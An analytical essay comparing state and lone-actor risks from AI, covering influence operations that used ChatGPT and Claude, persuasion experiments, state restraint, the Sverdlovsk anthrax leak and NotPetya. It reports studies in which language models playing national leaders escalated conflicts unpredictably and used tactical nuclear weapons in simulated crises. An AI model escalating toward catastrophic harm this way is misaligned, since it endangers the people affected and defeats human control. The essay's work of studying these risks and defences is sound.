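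The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though it also produced forged letters and scripts for false "leaked" recordings. Some of those reports were dishonest. The operators asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could claim as their own work, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports also appeared to inflate the campaigns' effects with misleading calculations. Some Soviet weapons scientists similarly misled their managers with false results. An official who relies on such reports may keep funding methods that do not work, a risk that individuals avoid because they have no superior to impress.

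The Iranian campaign used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and draft emails offering them to editors. Almost 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the social media activity Category Two, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. The same people used the same AI model for both, so the difference probably came from the editors who accepted the articles and put them in front of their readers.

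In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly concluded that attempts to use its Gemini model had not created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns. People running campaigns from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia had used Gemini for research, writing, translation and coding, but Google had not found the resulting content in circulation. It also found videos on the open internet from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload that imitated real journalists, probably with cloned voices. Google considers this an improvement on a tactic the campaign had used for years.

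### Persuasion in a paid conversation

Controlled experiments have found that AI is persuasive, although Google's finding might suggest otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

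The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's views an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI models moved views 4.6 points further than the debaters. Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved views 4.1 points further than they did.

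The AI models' advantage apparently came from how much they could write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which would help a propagandist.

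The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their views, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

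### From the experiment to an unwilling public

The experiment provided each persuader with a willing listener, whom an influence operation has to find for itself. The participants were paid, had chosen to take part and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, whereas most people give a stranger's political post a few seconds. A short post also has little room for the dozens of claims that made AI persuasive, so AI's advantage may be much smaller on social media than in a long chat.

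A simple formula separates the two problems:

average effect = share of people who hold a conversation × effect of each conversation

Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 0.5% of them (an invented figure) hold a full conversation. If AI has the same immediate effect as in the follow-up sample, 12.9 points, the average effect across the million is about 0.065 points. With human persuaders it is about 0.037. After ten months the AI's average effect falls to less than 0.01 points. Doubling the share of people who hold a full conversation would raise the average as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. But effects on small groups can be larger than the average, and a few thousand changed votes might decide a very close election.

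AI also removes the labour cost of those conversations. At 14 minutes each, 5,000 conversations would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. A government can easily pay for that, but a lone actor probably can't. A model can hold many conversations at once, so a lone actor gains more from it than a government does, provided people reply.

An operation can get replies by impersonating someone its targets already know. The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin took over the identity of a real activist. They had Claude study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the deception. This method comes closer to the conditions of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment than a mass of false accounts does, but they tested only strangers and suggest that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust.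 The method also works only as long as the deception lasts, and Anthropic could not establish how much influence it had.

### Production and reach

Most influence operations are now limited by how many people they reach rather than how much they can produce. The clearest example is the French advertising agency, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by more than 250 commenting accounts, and got little response. More articles would hardly have helped. States face the same limit but have more ways to ease it.

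AI has narrowed the gap between states and others in producing content for influence operations. The operator in Bangladesh used a simple program and 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which once would have needed a team of writers. Commercial suppliers make production easier still. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the security firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell these services. Their potential customers include political parties and wealthy individuals as well as governments.

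A state can reach more people than a lone attacker because it can pay for broadcasters, front organisations and people on the ground, and keep paying when a campaign fails. States had these advantages before AI. Anthropic found former and current staff of Russian state media using Claude as a kind of assistant editor, which let one person produce far more than before but did not give the newsroom a larger audience. The one Telegram post for which Anthropic gives a figure had about 2,000 views.

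States also have to win trust and avoid removal by platforms, though these obstacles limit them unevenly. Researchers who followed Operation Overload found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts while X had done very little, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The campaign also emailed its fabrications to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a published correction would spread the material further. It would have needed this less if its own accounts had attracted a large audience.

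Some campaigners can avoid much of this friction because they don't need to hide. *Generative Propaganda* (not the similarly titled article on DC Weekly) interviewed political consultants and influencers in India. It found that they used AI to persuade rather than deceive, and often made its use obvious to reduce legal risks. A domestic party can address its own supporters openly, but a foreign government that revealed itself would lose the credibility it hoped to gain from appearing local.

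A government usually has its largest advantage when it targets its own population, because it can own the broadcasters, block rival sources and punish critics. The Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report paid to spread their content through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. But a government that controls the media at home could already reach its population without AI, so AI adds risk there mainly by making content cheaper and targeting more precise.

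Whoever controls a popular chatbot does not have to find an audience, because people already choose to use it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could shape public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government with power over a developer could try to use that influence. It would then have both the long conversations of the experiment and the audience that most covert campaigns lack. None of the campaigns that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe worked this way.

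## What restrains states when practical obstacles do not

A government may have the staff, money and laboratories for an attack and still decide against it. In the earlier worked example, the imaginary state had a 38% chance of success if it tried, but only a 1% chance of trying. Raising that 1% to 2% would add about eleven times as much risk as AI help with planning did. AI's effect on states' willingness to attack could therefore matter more than its effect on their ability to.

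### Why states hold back

A government has territory, armed forces and an economy that an enemy can attack, and its leaders usually want to stay in power. Fear of retaliation therefore gives it a strong reason not to launch a catastrophic attack. Many lone actors fear prison, but a person who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear punishment.

Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press report that investigators traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of attacks with moderate or high death tolls in the United States or a major ally's territory. Countries search harder when more people die, and they rely mostly on intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies rather than laboratory analysis.

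These figures suggest that lone actors and small groups seldom stay anonymous after a major attack either, but being identified matters less to someone who wants the credit or is already dead.

Part of Lieber and Press's argument applies only to nuclear weapons. They expect investigators to find a state sponsor quickly because few countries sponsor terrorism and, of those, only Pakistan had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. Many more countries can grow bacteria or write malware. An epidemic, unlike a nuclear explosion, may also look natural at first.

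A state also risks harming its own people, especially with a contagious disease, which its troops and travellers could carry home. Some lone actors want to protect their families or the supporters of their cause, but others want to kill as many people as possible and do not care where the victims live.

Treaties apply to governments more directly than to individuals. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Members must also outlaw this work within their borders, but such laws are unlikely to deter someone already planning mass murder.

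Domestic politics can restrain a government too. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes that when President Nixon renounced offensive biological research in November 1969, the United States faced growing pressure at home and abroad over its use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Secrecy weakens this restraint even in democracies. Sullivan notes that governments can use state secrets rules to keep military technology out of court, and that the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes. A lone actor answers to no voters or colleagues, though a friend or relative may still call the police.

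These restraints make most states less willing than a committed lone attacker to cause a catastrophe. As far as is publicly known, no state has carried out a large biological attack since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. But Cross and Carus found that governments mostly saw little military use for such weapons, so that record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

Restraints also weaken when circumstances change. A ruler who expects to lose a war and be overthrown has less to fear from retaliation, and a government may risk a small covert operation if it expects only a mild response. In February 2026, five European countries accused Russia of killing the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost* (2026) argues that Russia had faced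 no meaningful penalties as a member of the treaty banning chemical weapons. FDD is an advocacy group that favours tougher penalties, and the murder of one prisoner is very different from an attack on a city. But if the accusation is correct, neither the treaty nor the risk of discovery prevented the killing.

### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme and kept it running as a member. Britain and the United States had already ended their offensive work on anthrax. A treaty can make cheating more attractive when other countries have given up a weapon, because the cheater may become the only country that has it.

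The Convention has no inspectors to check members' compliance. In July 2025 the International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposed a permanent body to assess compliance, using remote monitoring and some on-site checks. Such checks are still needed. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports that the US State Department has repeated its assessment that North Korea has an offensive programme. According to The Washington Times (2025), the same State Department report found that China's military was using AI in biological research with potential military applications. This finding does not show that China is using AI to develop a weapon.

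The best-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the Convention took effect happened in April 1979 at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, did not replace it and ran the machinery for several hours. Anthrax spores escaped into the air. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports at least 66 deaths, with human cases up to 4 km downwind and animal cases up to 50 km away. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

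Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, although knowing might have helped those authorities save more lives, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. After press reports appeared, American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. But it took until 1994 for Meselson and colleagues to show, in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the plant, in line with the wind.

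Discovery damaged relations with the United States but did not stop the programme, which continued for at least another 13 years. Outsiders needed 15 years to establish what had happened, and a treaty restrains a government less when that takes so long.

The anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk killed more people than the 2001 anthrax letters and Aum's biological attacks combined. Deterrence can influence a decision to attack, but it cannot prevent an accident such as a worker forgetting to replace a filter. Lone actors can have accidents too, but they are unlikely to be producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

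### NotPetya

Cyber weapons can also escape their owners' control. On 27 June 2017, hackers released NotPetya, malware disguised as ransomware that permanently scrambled the data on infected computers. They had hidden it in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the malware spread from one computer in Odessa through the shipping company Maersk's global network and paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports.

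Estimates of the damage differ widely because they cover different losses. Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House assessment of $10 billion in total. The security company Cybereason counted $1.2 billion, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, this included only companies that had reported losses by then. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia whose reported costs total about $1.8 billion. It estimates that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits because their suppliers had stopped working.

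The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage from NotPetya was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The estimate probably reflects infected computers rather than money lost, since many of the largest known losses were elsewhere.

The British and American governments blamed Russia's military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had also infected Russian computers, according to Fortune (2018). Crosignani and colleagues write that the malware spread beyond its target by accident, while Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Both accounts may be partly right, but Russia is unlikely to have wanted to infect its own state companies Rosneft and Gazprom.

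Russia's punishment for NotPetya was light compared with the damage. The American and British governments condemned the attack, and the US Treasury announced sanctions in March 2018. Before the sanctions, the political scientist Ben Buchanan asked in E&E News' *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia* whether attribution means anything without a response. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya and the one on Ukraine's electricity supply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, members of the same unit carried out cyberattacks in April 2018 against investigators of a nerve agent poisoning and in 2019 against Georgia's parliament. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, public attribution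 did not stop the unit.

NotPetya's damage was mostly financial, although it cut two Pennsylvania hospitals off from essential computer systems for about a week. A mass killing would probably have brought a stronger response. Deterrence may therefore work better against attacks that kill many people than against attacks that cost billions of dollars.

### Theft and transfer

Part of NotPetya came from the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for five years so that it could use an exploit called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. A month later, the exploit helped spread WannaCry, malware that infected computers in more than 150 countries and that the White House attributed to North Korea. The makers of NotPetya then used it too, and American restraint did not bind any of the others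 who had obtained the exploit.

Lieber and Press argue that no state would gain from deliberately giving terrorists a nuclear weapon, because the victim would trace it and retaliate. A sponsor would also want a partner it trusted, which would make the connection easier to find. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) that nuclear terrorism remains a danger even so. Levi, a specialist in nuclear security, likewise distinguishes an authorised transfer from a security breach.

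Governments find it harder to deter such breaches. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, American policy since 2006 has been to hold states "fully accountable" if they help terrorists get nuclear weapons. Whether this should also apply to states that are merely negligent is highly contentious. The threat of punishment may lead a government to improve its security, but may also lead it to conceal a theft. People with dangerous skills can also emigrate, although the Soviet evidence suggests that each takes only part of a team's knowledge.

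### How AI could change restraint

AI makes some operations cheaper. This may not make a government much more willing to start a war, since political and military consequences usually matter more than the cost of programmers. But it can lead a government to run more operations, any of which could get out of control. If each destructive cyber operation had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of spreading far beyond its target, the chance of at least one such accident would be 18% over ten operations and 64% over fifty. AI agents might reduce the risk per operation by checking whose network they had entered, or increase it by misunderstanding their instructions.

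AI could also make attribution harder. Investigators often recognise hackers by their code, language and habits, and groups that use the same models and public tools may be hard to tell apart. However, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attackers can stay anonymous more easily in minor attacks than in complex operations against valuable targets, because complex operations leave more clues. AI can help investigators search through those clues.

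The recent cases support both views. Anthropic linked Russian espionage to the hackers who kept rebuilding their malware, but it did not establish whether a government was directing the Changsha group.

This kind of uncertainty makes proxies useful, which are groups that act for a government while allowing it to deny involvement. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) describes relationships between governments and hackers that range from close control to mere toleration. AI increases the number of small groups capable of useful work, so a government has more potential proxies. But AI could also let a government agency do the same work itself with fewer people, avoiding the risk that a contractor talks, disobeys or uses the tools for its own crimes. Too few cases have been published to establish whether AI is leading states to use proxies more.

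Faster operations could give leaders less time to check what happened before they respond. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five language models as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game. These experiments are a reason not to let models make such decisions. They are weaker evidence about human leaders who use AI for advice because those leaders, unlike a model in a game, have families and countries to lose.

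Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations have rarely led to wider conflict. They attribute this partly to the operations' long preparation times and limited, uncertain effects, which make them poor tools for immediate retaliation. AI could shorten preparation, but it would not necessarily make the effects larger or more certain, so the pattern could still hold.

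Sullivan thinks that rivalry pushes armed forces to adopt AI early and that governments are unlikely to agree on even modest legal limits. But a government that launched a covert biological attack would risk retaliation, however quickly its army had adopted AI.

### Defences that work against a rich attacker

Defence can limit harm even when a state has the means and the will to attack. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer resilience to restrictions on AI models because it spreads defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. Their proposals vary in how well they work against a state.

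| Defence | Against a lone actor | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software, separating networks, keeping backups | Blocks many attacks and limits the rest | Still limits damage, but a state may have secret exploits |
| Disease surveillance, treatment and vaccines | Help whatever the source of the disease | Help too, unless the state has designed the disease to evade them |
| Screening gene-synthesis orders | Can block a supplier the attacker needs | Matters little if the state can make its own DNA |
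| Tracking dangerous materials | Makes them harder to obtain | Matters little if the state has its own collections |
| Banning AI accounts | Interrupts access to the best models | Matters less if the state runs its own model |

NotPetya is a useful test of the first row because the attacker was a state, according to the American and British governments. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw that NotPetya used in March 2017, about 15 weeks before the attack. Patching was not enough, because the malware could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. The attackers had also spread the malware through M.E.Doc's software updates, so customers who installed them were infected.

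Separating networks made a clear difference. Crosignani and colleagues report that the advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Maersk, whose staff had warned about poor separation, lost about $300 million. The two businesses are too different for a precise comparison, because Maersk runs ports that an attack can close. Maersk also lost every copy of an essential network directory except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected the office. An offline backup would have given the same protection.

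Disease surveillance and vaccines also work regardless of how much money the attacker has. Doctors can treat anthrax with antibiotics if they recognise it early, but the Soviet government kept its own doctors uninformed during the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A state laboratory may try to defeat a known defence. Sahl and colleagues describe Soviet and later Russian research that produced an anthrax strain that overcame a standard vaccine in animal studies. The stated purpose of the research was to study immunity. The strain that killed people in Sverdlovsk had no sign of genetic engineering. Surveillance that looks for unusual illness, rather than a fixed list of diseases, is harder to evade by altering a pathogen.

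Screening and account bans still have some use against states. A government without its own synthesis equipment would have to build a facility, buy through a front company or risk having its order refused, and each option takes time or leaves evidence. But these measures work best against people who depend on someone else's services.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. A wealthy attacker may therefore face a hospital or small utility whose defences depend on funding that has not been approved.

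Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to models can gain at most a few months, because open-weight models follow closely and other states can match the leading ones. The measured lag for cyber tasks is roughly consistent with this. They worry that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to make the restrictions last. They also accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time.

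In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, gives more importance to the time before dangerous capabilities spread. She agrees that they will spread, but calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" that society should use to prepare. A few months are enough to find and patch many software flaws, but they are little time to prepare for a biological threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after large trials took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. An international plan aims to cut this to 100 days, which would make the same delay much more valuable.

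Defenders can waste the time they gain, as they did with EternalBlue. Millions of computers still lacked the necessary updates when NotPetya arrived, six weeks after WannaCry had demonstrated the danger in May 2017. The delay also helps defenders less against a state that develops or steals an equally capable model, because that state does not have to wait for a release.
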